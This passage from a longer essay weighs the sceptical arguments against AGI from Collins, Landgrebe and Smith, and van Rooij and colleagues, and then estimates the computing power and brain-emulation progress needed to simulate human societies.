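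He also no longer claims that no route is in sight. He thinks a machine with a human-like moral sense would have to grow up in something like a family, as the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky did when researchers tried to teach them language. The machine would need to understand speech and recognise objects, abilities that he writes "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology". He isn't sure this upbringing would work, but he can't see what else would.

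A referee told Collins that newer models had made the paper out of date before it appeared. He replied that losing one example did not matter, and that if developers had really eliminated fabrication, people could use his argument to work out where to look for the mechanism. He sees outside critics as a "red team" who say that machines will never do one thing without first doing another, and who learn something when they turn out to be wrong. That is a reasonable way to study intelligence, but a "never" that serves as a challenge to engineers is a poor basis for a forecast.

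Collins, Thorne and several colleagues later sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds, which they trace mainly to where the models get their information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, such as making a claim without first considering whether one knows enough to make it. Four arise from the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. They give one example of each kind, which shows that the failure happens but not how often it happens or whether the next model will share it. A childhood also seems unlikely to correct the technical mistakes.

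### The fringe paper and the post-apocalyptic goat

Collins's strongest evidence for tacit judgement is a survey of physicists. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave specialists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One praised its clear figures and well-explained equations, but they all recognised it as fringe science and left it alone.

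Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for this, seven of which came from the physicists. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him. He had little record of achievement, and the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people. The style was subtly wrong, and the time for attacks on relativity of this sort had passed. Collins added the eighth reason, that a scientist's training directs attention towards some things and away from others.

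He and Thorne conclude that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other in small closed groups, in conversations that no language model has access to. The survey is good evidence about how physicists decide, but he and Thorne never gave the fringe paper to a model, so their claim about machines is an inference.

The inference is weaker than it looks because much of what the physicists relied on is on record. A program with a search engine could look up the journal, the author's other work and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne allow that models might stumble on similar criteria through written sources, but they argue that physicists would not accept a statistical measure of relevance because it would also screen out every radical new idea. That is a real difficulty, but physicists face it too, and one respondent admitted to the risk of missing "an unknown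 Einstein". A direct test would give models and physicists the same unfamiliar papers and compare which ones they dismiss.

Collins and Thorne put two other questions to models. One was whether vaccines cause autism. Every model on their panel said no, which Collins and Thorne attribute to the settled literature or to corrections by developers. The other was a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins the car two times in three.

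In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave it to 20 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All 20 recommended switching. The researchers also explained the original puzzle to some people and then asked them the same question. All ten who gave usable answers said a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case sticking with the first box is the better choice.

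The difference is striking, but the comparison was uneven. The people had just heard the standard solution, so they would naturally ask why the question mentions the apocalypse, whereas the models were given the question without that solution. The researchers also left out four of the fourteen human replies, two of which gave an answer but no reason. The 20 models are not independent of one another either, since six are versions of ChatGPT and four are versions of Gemini.

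Collins and Thorne argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people discuss each new puzzle in writing and the models absorb the discussion. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, and a year or so later it succeeded. They expect the same to happen with the goat, and they expect models to fail any truly new question in the meantime. They don't deny that better designs and training help too.

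As it stands, this theory is hard to refute. If models fail the new puzzle, that confirms it, and if they later succeed, the explanation is that they must have read the answer. Only unpublished puzzles can decide the matter, and Collins tried one. In his version nobody could see through the doors, but each goat left droppings as it entered its box. ChatGPT got the answer right, and he and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is a single case, but under their theory such a success should not happen. The panel is also about a year and a half old, so it cannot show how current models handle new questions.

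### Whether taking part is necessary

Baum thought Collins's book was probably right that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would struggle with language for which it had few precedents, but he doubted the book's sociological argument. About ten years earlier, he had helped survey AGI specialists on whether AGI would need a physical robot, a virtual body or only a channel for text or speech. Most of them thought text or speech would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right, though he called the question difficult to resolve. A poll of AGI researchers is weak evidence, since people who doubt the project tend not to join the field. Still, his doubt about the sociology has held up better than his agreement about language.

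In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland went further than Collins and argued that AGI is impossible in principle. He revived an argument by Hubert Dreyfus, an earlier critic of AI, that computers have no body, childhood or cultural practice. Fjelland concluded that they are not in the world, so they cannot acquire the tacit knowledge that general intelligence needs. This argument rests on how people come to know things, unlike the impossibility proofs that some other sceptics offer, so it too needs the added premise that only the human process will work. Being in the world also comes in degrees, and a program that orders a laboratory test and acts on the result is already partly in the world.

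Bakshi, the lawyer whose July 2026 preprint lists the collective preconditions of general intelligence, tries to make the requirement testable. Under his cultural transmission constraint, an intelligent system must be able to inherit, reinterpret and extend earlier knowledge. For example, a model can learn from every published judgment, but it has never decided a dispute or written an opinion that a later court cited. In Bakshi's view, it therefore has the products of legal culture without taking part in the process that creates them.

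Bakshi attaches a prediction to this that could be tested by scoring many models on cultural transmission (T), institutional intelligence (I, the capacity to work within rule-governed organisations) and causal reasoning (C). He expects the correlation between T and I scores, ρ(T, I), to be clearly higher than either ρ(T, C) or ρ(I, C), because T and I are both social abilities. He would count the prediction as refuted if, across at least ten comparisons between models, ρ(T, C) was as high as ρ(T, I) within a 95% confidence interval.

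Bakshi, to his credit, names a result that would count against his argument, but his test cannot show whether a machine has to take part in a culture to acquire the abilities it measures. A high ρ(T, I) would show only that the two abilities rise and fall together. He suggests measuring T by how well a model generalises to a new field from a few examples, and a model that has never taken part in a culture could score well on that. He concedes that it is harder to establish that a machine needs to take part in a culture than that it needs the culture's products. He also declines to predict when AGI will arrive or to call it impossible.

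Collins has spent longer than almost anyone looking for work that a machine cannot do without being socialised. Models could do his simpler examples once they had enough text. This fits Griffiths's account of human limits, which implies that humans get around their limited experience by taking part in a community. The fringe paper remains a good candidate for such work, but nobody has reported testing a model on it.

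Collins defines successful AI as a "social prosthesis", which can take a person's place in society without anyone noticing. A machine could fall short of that and still count as AGI. Collins and Thorne themselves expect computers to contribute to fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles.

The argument holds up best for new knowledge. At first, there is little to read about a scientific idea, and the people who understand it are talking to each other. A model trained on publications will learn about it late, as would a physicist who never left the library. But Collins and Thorne describe how this might change. Models can now handle speech, or soon will, so one could listen to a group of physicists and learn from their talk much as Collins did. Collins and Thorne think it would still lack a general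 apprenticeship in physics, which Collins says he lacked too, and they worry about who would control what it learned. Those are problems of access and training, and physicists could start on access by letting a model listen to their discussions.

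## The argument that minds and societies cannot be computed

Harry Collins doubts that anyone knows how to bring a machine into a society, but he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim to have proved that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, whatever software people invent. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher. Both are enthusiastic about AI for narrow tasks, but they think nobody will ever build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow.

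### From complex systems to the impossibility of AGI

Landgrebe and Smith count an AI as an AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people are, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

- The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system, in software.
- Emulating a system in software takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
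- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- So AGI is impossible.

They accept that brains obey physical laws and don't appeal to a soul, but they argue that mathematicians can't turn those laws into a usable model of something so complex. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system by seven properties, which Simon (2023) goes through in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. A complex system gains and loses parts over time, and the parts can start to interact in new ways. The parts also play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, so nobody can describe them by mass and velocity alone, as one can with planets. Several of the basic physical forces act together. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps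 shifting. The system is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

The remaining property, non-ergodicity, means that an average over many copies of a system doesn't show what will happen to one copy over time. Suppose a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 when a coin lands heads and by 0.6 when it lands tails. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5% per toss, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a gambler who gets heads half the time loses about 5% per toss, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 tosses, the typical gambler has about half a percent of the original money left, but a few very lucky gamblers raise the average to about 130 times the original amount.

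A computer can simulate this game, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith's case is more plausible for brains and other living systems, which they think have all seven properties.

They contrast complex systems with logic systems, such as simple engineered devices, whose behaviour people can predict from physics and logic. They think nobody can build "adequate and synoptic" models of complex systems. Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), a longer reply to the book, quotes their definitions. A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or emulate its behaviour. It is adequate if the result meets the engineers' requirements, even if the model deviates from reality in ways that don't matter for those requirements.

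They support the claim with two arguments. The shorter one is that every computable model consists of basic mathematical functions, and anything built from those functions is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex one. The longer one is a survey of existing kinds of model, from neural networks to models of evolution, in which they conclude that each kind fails. One of their main examples is turbulence, which they call one of the simplest complex systems. They say nobody can model it well enough to compute how a turbulent fluid will flow.

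### Conversation and social life

Landgrebe and Smith consider a society even harder to model than a brain. They describe human languages and societies as "complex systems of complex systems", because each consists of people who are themselves complex systems. They treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so their case depends heavily on the argument about conversation.

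In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) describes Landgrebe and Smith's account of how people understand each other. Speakers share abilities and background knowledge, language narrows down what someone could mean, and each speaker has intentions of the moment. In their view, observers can describe and partly explain a conversation, but they can't predict it. Landgrebe and Smith add that a neural network can't learn to do so either, because conversations have no stable distribution from which to draw a representative sample. They make the same objection to training a network on ethical behaviour.

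The sampling problem is that any collection of transcripts can contain only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. If a speaker could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a ten-turn conversation could go 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways. But there are also roughly 10³⁰ ways to choose two fifteen-digit numbers, and a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add any pair. Counting possible conversations therefore can't show whether conversation is regular enough for a learner to generalise from a sample.

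Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail at conversation itself, yet the judges in the small Finnish experiment had trouble telling the model from a person. Passing as a person in a conversation isn't the same as understanding it, but the result is still some evidence against the prediction.

### The replies of Rapaport and Simon

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects to the word "impossible". He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but, in his view, offer evidence only for the first.

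Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the sense that no program can solve the halting problem. Solving it would mean deciding, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this by assuming one exists and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They also say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger discovery than calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never happen. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics.

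Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such accurate models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have. People constantly act on partial knowledge of the world, and Rapaport argues that they have to, because anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act. Engineers also do this when they build things they can't fully analyse, including steam engines.

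Rapaport is less fair when he takes "adequate" to mean "perfect". The book's definition allows any deviation that doesn't matter for the model's purpose, and Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that perfection plays any part in their argument. But if a model only has to be good enough for a purpose, then whether one exists depends on the purpose. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show for each kind of human work that no approximation will do, and they can't show that from general facts about complex systems.

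Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, makes a similar point about coping. In earlier work, Landgrebe and Smith had argued that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and markets, which no computer can model adequately. Simon objects that people don't cope with these systems as well as someone who had adequate models of them would. They can't say whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If coping only means muddling through like this, nothing shows that a computer couldn't do it too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument as Simon states it is flawed, but replied that it wasn't theirs.

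Simon also objects that an AGI only has to have human-level intelligence, not copy a particular person's brain. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody could build a model of one particular brain, since it might have to predict that person's every choice. He compares AGI with the drum machines of the 1980s, which made music even though they forced beats onto a rigid grid and couldn't reproduce the small irregularities of a human drummer.

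Landgrebe and Smith might answer that an artificial mind needs the same kind of complexity as a brain, even if it doesn't copy a particular brain. Simon thinks computers may already have it. Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, produces behaviour that people can discover only by running it. Training a neural network also has several of the seven properties, since the network's parameters keep changing and small differences can lead to different solutions. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program isn't a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. They may be right, but this matters for AGI only if intelligence depends on the complexity itself, which they haven't shown.

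All of this casts doubt on the first step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, that emulating the brain is the only way to build AGI. The sceptical argument about groups needed a similar premise, that only the human process can do the work, but did not have it. The step is also hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which a machine that copes as well as people do is an AGI however it works. In their reply, *What Is a Machine?*, Schulz and Hastings add that the argument presupposes today's kind of AI, a trained model running on a digital computer. Landgrebe and Smith insist that they have covered the alternatives too, and their book does contain arguments against several of them.

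The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument. According to the publisher's list of changes, it adds a chapter on the status of physics that grounds the argument in the limitations of physics, extends the argument to large language models, and discusses practical know-how. Limits on physics could help to show that nobody can predict a brain, but Rapaport's and Simon's main objection is that AGI may not require anyone to make such predictions.

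In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a 2026 follow-up, Landgrebe and Smith respond to two theoretical objections. One is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the principle is true, it covers brains, but it is a conjecture about physics, and they are entitled to question it. The other comes from the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy.

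They also dismiss rising benchmark scores because test questions leak into training data, some tests are badly built, and developers optimise for the tests. These problems are real and weaken the evidence that machines are becoming more capable, but they aren't evidence that machines can't become so.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

The universal approximation theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone can find it from data in a reasonable time. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues address this gap in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept that human thought may be a form of computation. But they argue that producing it by machine learning is intractable, meaning the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

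They make the engineer's task look easy. An imaginary engineer can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, without errors, and may use any learning method. Each example pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, the subset Bₛ contains those that are appropriate in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that for situations drawn from the distribution D of human life:

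Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If five out of a hundred possible behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which may be tiny and may shrink as situations become more complicated, though not too fast. This requirement is far weaker than any that people would set for an AGI, so if meeting it is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a person should be too.

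The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here, called Perfect-vs-Chance, starts with strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1. The task is to find out which of two things is true, given a guarantee that one of them is. Either some program of length K or less predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked.

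1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour a person would choose. There are two behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run the learning method on the examples and take the program it produces.
3. Test that program on new examples. About 1/ε² of them are enough to tell a real margin of ε from luck.
4. If the program beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, none exists, because the method would otherwise have found something better than guessing.

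The engineer could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That problem is NP-hard, at least when reductions may use random choices, so she could also solve many scheduling, routing and packing problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all of these problems quickly. If they are right, the fast learning method doesn't exist.

The steps are sound, but the first rests on a large assumption, that any set of labelled strings could be a record of human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects to this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. The theorem shows that no fast method succeeds on every possible distribution D, but an engineer only needs a method that succeeds on the distribution that describes human beings. Van Rooij and colleagues never specify its properties.

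The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if all the cities lie along one straight road, because the salesman can drive from one end to the other. At the opposite extreme, the labels in a learning problem might come from a good cipher with a secret key. A short program containing the key would predict every label, but nobody could find that program by studying examples. The theorem applies to human behaviour only if predicting that behaviour is more like breaking the cipher than like planning a route along the straight road.

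Nothing else in the proof depends on people. If one replaced the situations with photographs and the behaviours with the labels "cat" and "no cat", the same steps would show that no machine can learn to recognise cats. Machines learned to do this years ago, because photographs of cats have a lot of structure. Human behaviour has structure too, and children pick up much of it from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with the results of a long evolution, but developers also choose their networks rather than searching blindly through all programs.

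Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to prove things about it, and account for the built-in biases that make particular learning systems find some patterns much more easily than others. Until then, the theorem is a good answer to the claim that enough data guarantees success on any problem, but it gives no reason to expect failure at learning human-like behaviour.

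### Predicting what happens to people

Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge to test directly how well people and their statistical methods can predict human lives, and described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used data on 4,242 families from a study that had followed American children born around 2000, with interviews and assessments at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The data included 12,942 variables about the families.

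The organisers had also collected data at age fifteen but hadn't yet released it. They asked research teams to predict six outcomes from it: the child's school grades, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction from the home, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Teams saw the answers for half the families and used any method they liked. The organisers scored 160 teams on families whose answers nobody outside the project had seen:

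R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means a typical error about 11% smaller than from predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means one less than 3% smaller. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that the organisers chose on a domain expert's advice. The teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whichever method they used.

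This is strong evidence that rich survey data doesn't make individual lives predictable six years ahead, but it doesn't show why. Some causes may have been missing from the data or badly measured, and a few thousand families may be too few to learn from when there are thousands of variables. The result is also little evidence of a gap between humans and machines, because the experts who designed the simple model and the teams that trained the complex ones all did badly. AGI has to match what people can do, and nobody has shown that people can predict these outcomes well.

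### Three claims that the weather keeps apart

In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith write that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, in the way that a forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison is useful because it separates three claims that people often conflate when they say that nobody can compute a society: that nobody can forecast a particular society's future, that nobody can reproduce the process by which a society works, and that nobody can do a society's cognitive work by other means.

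Chaos is a good reason to believe the claim about forecasts. A simple example is a formula that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If two starting points differ by a millionth, the gap between them doubles, on average, at every step. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the two sequences no longer resemble each other after about twenty steps. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately delays this by only about three steps, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, which is why better instruments have extended their forecasts by days, not months.

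A system can be unpredictable even when it is easy to compute. A computer can evaluate the formula above in almost no time, but errors in the starting point grow however fast the computer is. Rapaport confuses the two problems when he takes Landgrebe and Smith's statement that an approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality" to suggest that complete models of such systems are hard to compute in the sense of NP. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about how long a computation takes, so neither it nor the argument from chaos can substitute for the other.

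A chaotic process can still be simulated. Nobody can predict x after a hundred steps without knowing its starting value almost perfectly, but anyone can run the formula and get a typical sequence. Over a long run, x will almost always spend a third of its time below ¼. Similarly, a climate model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2040, but it can produce realistic seasons and storms. Simon makes this point about hurricanes, noting that modellers can capture what they are generally like even when they can't predict where a particular one will come ashore.

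A society is harder to simulate than the weather, because scientists have equations for moving air but not for people, and because people read forecasts about themselves and change their plans. If societies are also non-ergodic, meaning that one early accident can send a country down a different path for centuries, a single long simulation won't reveal how likely each path was. Modellers can run the simulation many times from slightly different starts, as weather forecasters do, but they have only one real history to check the results against. A simulated society may therefore be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers have to test simulations against real people and groups, but the difficulty of checking them doesn't prove that simulation is impossible.

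The claim about cognitive work is that computers could do the work without simulating the people who do it now. A farmer who needs water can dig a well and install a pump without being able to forecast rain or simulate a cloud. Similarly, a satellite receiver can replace the harbour team without simulating it. Neither chaos nor the Fragile Families results count against this kind of replacement. The theorem about learning doesn't either, because it concerns programs that learn to imitate human behaviour, not programs that solve problems in other ways.

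Landgrebe and Smith reject this possibility because they think only an emulation of the brain could do such work in general. They say a machine will make mistakes such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or missing a pun. Rapaport points out that people make both mistakes too. Anyone can test whether a machine makes them without first settling whether mathematics can model a brain.

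## How much computing a simulated population would need

Even if a society can be computed in principle, simulating one might take more computers than anyone will ever own. One can roughly estimate the computing needed by multiplying the amount for a single brain by the number of people, then adding the amount for communication between them.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) addresses the first step and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith measures computing in operations per second, where an operation is one addition, multiplication or similar calculation on a pair of numbers. He puts the most trust in a method that counts signals. A brain passes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second across its synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each.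 This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second.

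He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His figures also assume that the right software already exists, though it may be very hard to create. They estimate the computing needed to match what a brain can do, which may be far less than the computing needed to copy a particular person's brain.

### From one brain to eight billion

Carlsmith estimates the computing needed for only one brain, so the figures for groups are his range multiplied by the number of people. For the world's population of about 8.2 billion, his central value of 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain gives 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations a second. The last column converts the central value into Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chips in 2023 and 2024, which can each do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second.

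| Group | Low | Central | High | H100s (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | half of one |
| Firm of 1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 500 |
| Research field of 100,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| Humanity | 8.2 × 10²² | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 billion |

The research group Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the AI data centre with the most computing power, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. It could match 22 research fields at the central value, but only a fifth of one at the high value. A sceptic who says that intelligence belongs to groups usually means a group such as a laboratory, a firm or a profession, and computing power is probably not the obstacle to emulating groups of that size.

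### When the chips would catch up

The world's AI chips don't yet provide enough computing power to simulate all of humanity, unless the requirement per person is near the bottom of the range. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and allows three months for buyers to install them. Together these chips could do about 4 × 10²² operations a second, which at the central value is enough for 40 million people, roughly the population of Canada.

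The time until the chips catch up depends on how fast the total grows:

years = log(required / installed) / log(yearly growth factor)

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The central value for the computing needed is 205 times the installed total. At that growth rate, capacity would reach this level in log 205 / log 2.6, or about 5.6 years, which is late 2031 counting from the end of March 2026. The table also gives results for a slower growth rate.

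| Value for one brain | Required / installed | Years at 2.6× a year | Years at 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2.05 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 10¹⁵ | 205 | 5.6 | 13 |
| 10¹⁷ | 20,500 | 10.4 | 24.5 |

With growth of 2.6× a year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 2.4 years, and a twofold error moves it by about nine months. This growth also limits the effect of errors in the chip count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses manufacturers' stated peak speeds for calculations with 8-bit numbers, but chips are slower in practice. If they achieved only a quarter of that speed, the central date would be about a year and a half later.

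The growth rate matters more, and there are good reasons to doubt it will last. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Money is one constraint. Companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that greatly accelerating chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the biggest builders were on track to be investing more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, though their borrowing can't keep growing forever. A case study of Anthropic on the same page concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

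Simulating humanity at the central value would take 4.1 billion H100s. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses, they would cost about $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output. Each draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be around 5,800 gigawatts. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and 8.2 billion human brains run on about 164 gigawatts. Newer chips do more per dollar and per watt, but they would have to improve a great deal within six years for the central date to be right.

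More efficient software could reduce the hardware needed. By Epoch AI's measure, the amount of work that installed chips can do when running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than the chips' raw speed. This gain helps anyone who wants to replace the work of a group, but not someone who wants to simulate neurons, because it comes from running language models more efficiently.

Memory may limit a simulation long before processing speed does. Carlsmith assumes that there is enough memory, but he mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network the size of a human brain. Storing the strengths of all its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than Izhikevich had, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20.2 million of them have about 1.6 million terabytes. That is enough to hold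 the connections of only about 160 brains, although the same chips could perform the operations of 40 million. Storing each connection more compactly might raise the number to one or two thousand. A system that did the same work without storing every connection could need much less memory.

### The cost of conversation

The links between people, which the sceptical argument treats as the source of human intelligence, need by far the least computing to simulate. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé and colleagues (2019) recorded people reading the same short texts aloud in 17 languages. They measured how many syllables the readers spoke per second and how much information each syllable carried. Languages with faster syllables carried less information in each one, and the average rate of information across the languages was about 39 bits a second.

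If all 8.2 billion people talked at once, at 39 bits per second each, they would produce about 40 gigabytes every second. A single H100 reads its memory more than 80 times faster than that. Counting listeners too doesn't change the result much, because a person can follow only one speaker at a time.

Everett would object that 39 bits a second leaves out tone, gesture and touch. A video call at 5 million bits a second carries tone and gesture, though not touch. Giving everyone on Earth such a call would take about 5 million gigabytes a second, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the rate at which the installed chips can read from memory.

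At the central estimate of brain computation, a brain performs about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations for every bit its owner speaks. Most of the computing needed to simulate a society would therefore go to simulating people's brains rather than the speech between them. For example, a three-digit bearing called out on a ship's navigation bridge carries only about ten bits, but the plotter needed years of training to turn it into a line on a chart, and a simulation would have to include what the plotter learned.

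Simulating a real society would also require information about what is in each member's mind, which more computing power wouldn't supply. An invented population could start from plausible values, but a copy of the physicists who study gravitational waves would need their actual memories, habits and opinions of each other, and nobody knows how to read these from a living brain.

### How far brain emulation has got

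Researchers in whole-brain emulation want to get this information from the brain itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap that defined the field, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the task into scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. The computing power needed for the last step depends on how much detail matters. They estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical activity within each neuron, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes the chemistry of metabolism.

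These figures are much higher than Carlsmith's because an emulation has to work the way the brain does. At 10²² operations a second, emulating one person would use a quarter of the world's installed AI computing power. Emulating everyone on Earth at the same rate would take 8.2 × 10³¹ operations a second. Even if installed computing power grew 2.6× a year, it would take more than 22 years to reach that total.

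Seventeen years later, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviewed progress in recording the activity of neurons, mapping their wiring, and building working models. The best results on whole brains come from very small animals.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated its neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not directly connected to. Michelucci (2016), in *Human Computation and Convergence*, had raised a similar worry about the human brain, which has about 10¹⁵ connections. Cells other than neurons also take part in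 signalling, so even a complete wiring map might not explain how people think.

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple model where each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, and they confirmed predictions in living flies. This is impressive for a model that treats nearly all neurons as alike. But the model reproduces only a few reflexes, and it contains nothing that one particular fly had learned.

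Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across almost the whole brain. ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish and tests how well models can forecast their activity. In mammals, the largest comparable project covers a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is about a million times larger than that sample and has roughly 700,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

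Nobody can emulate a society, or even one person. The lack of data is a bigger problem than the lack of chips. For example, an ordinary computer can run a network the size of a fly's brain, yet nobody has emulated everything a fly does. Michelucci's proposal avoids the problem because living people do the thinking and computers connect them.

### What Cotra's anchors count

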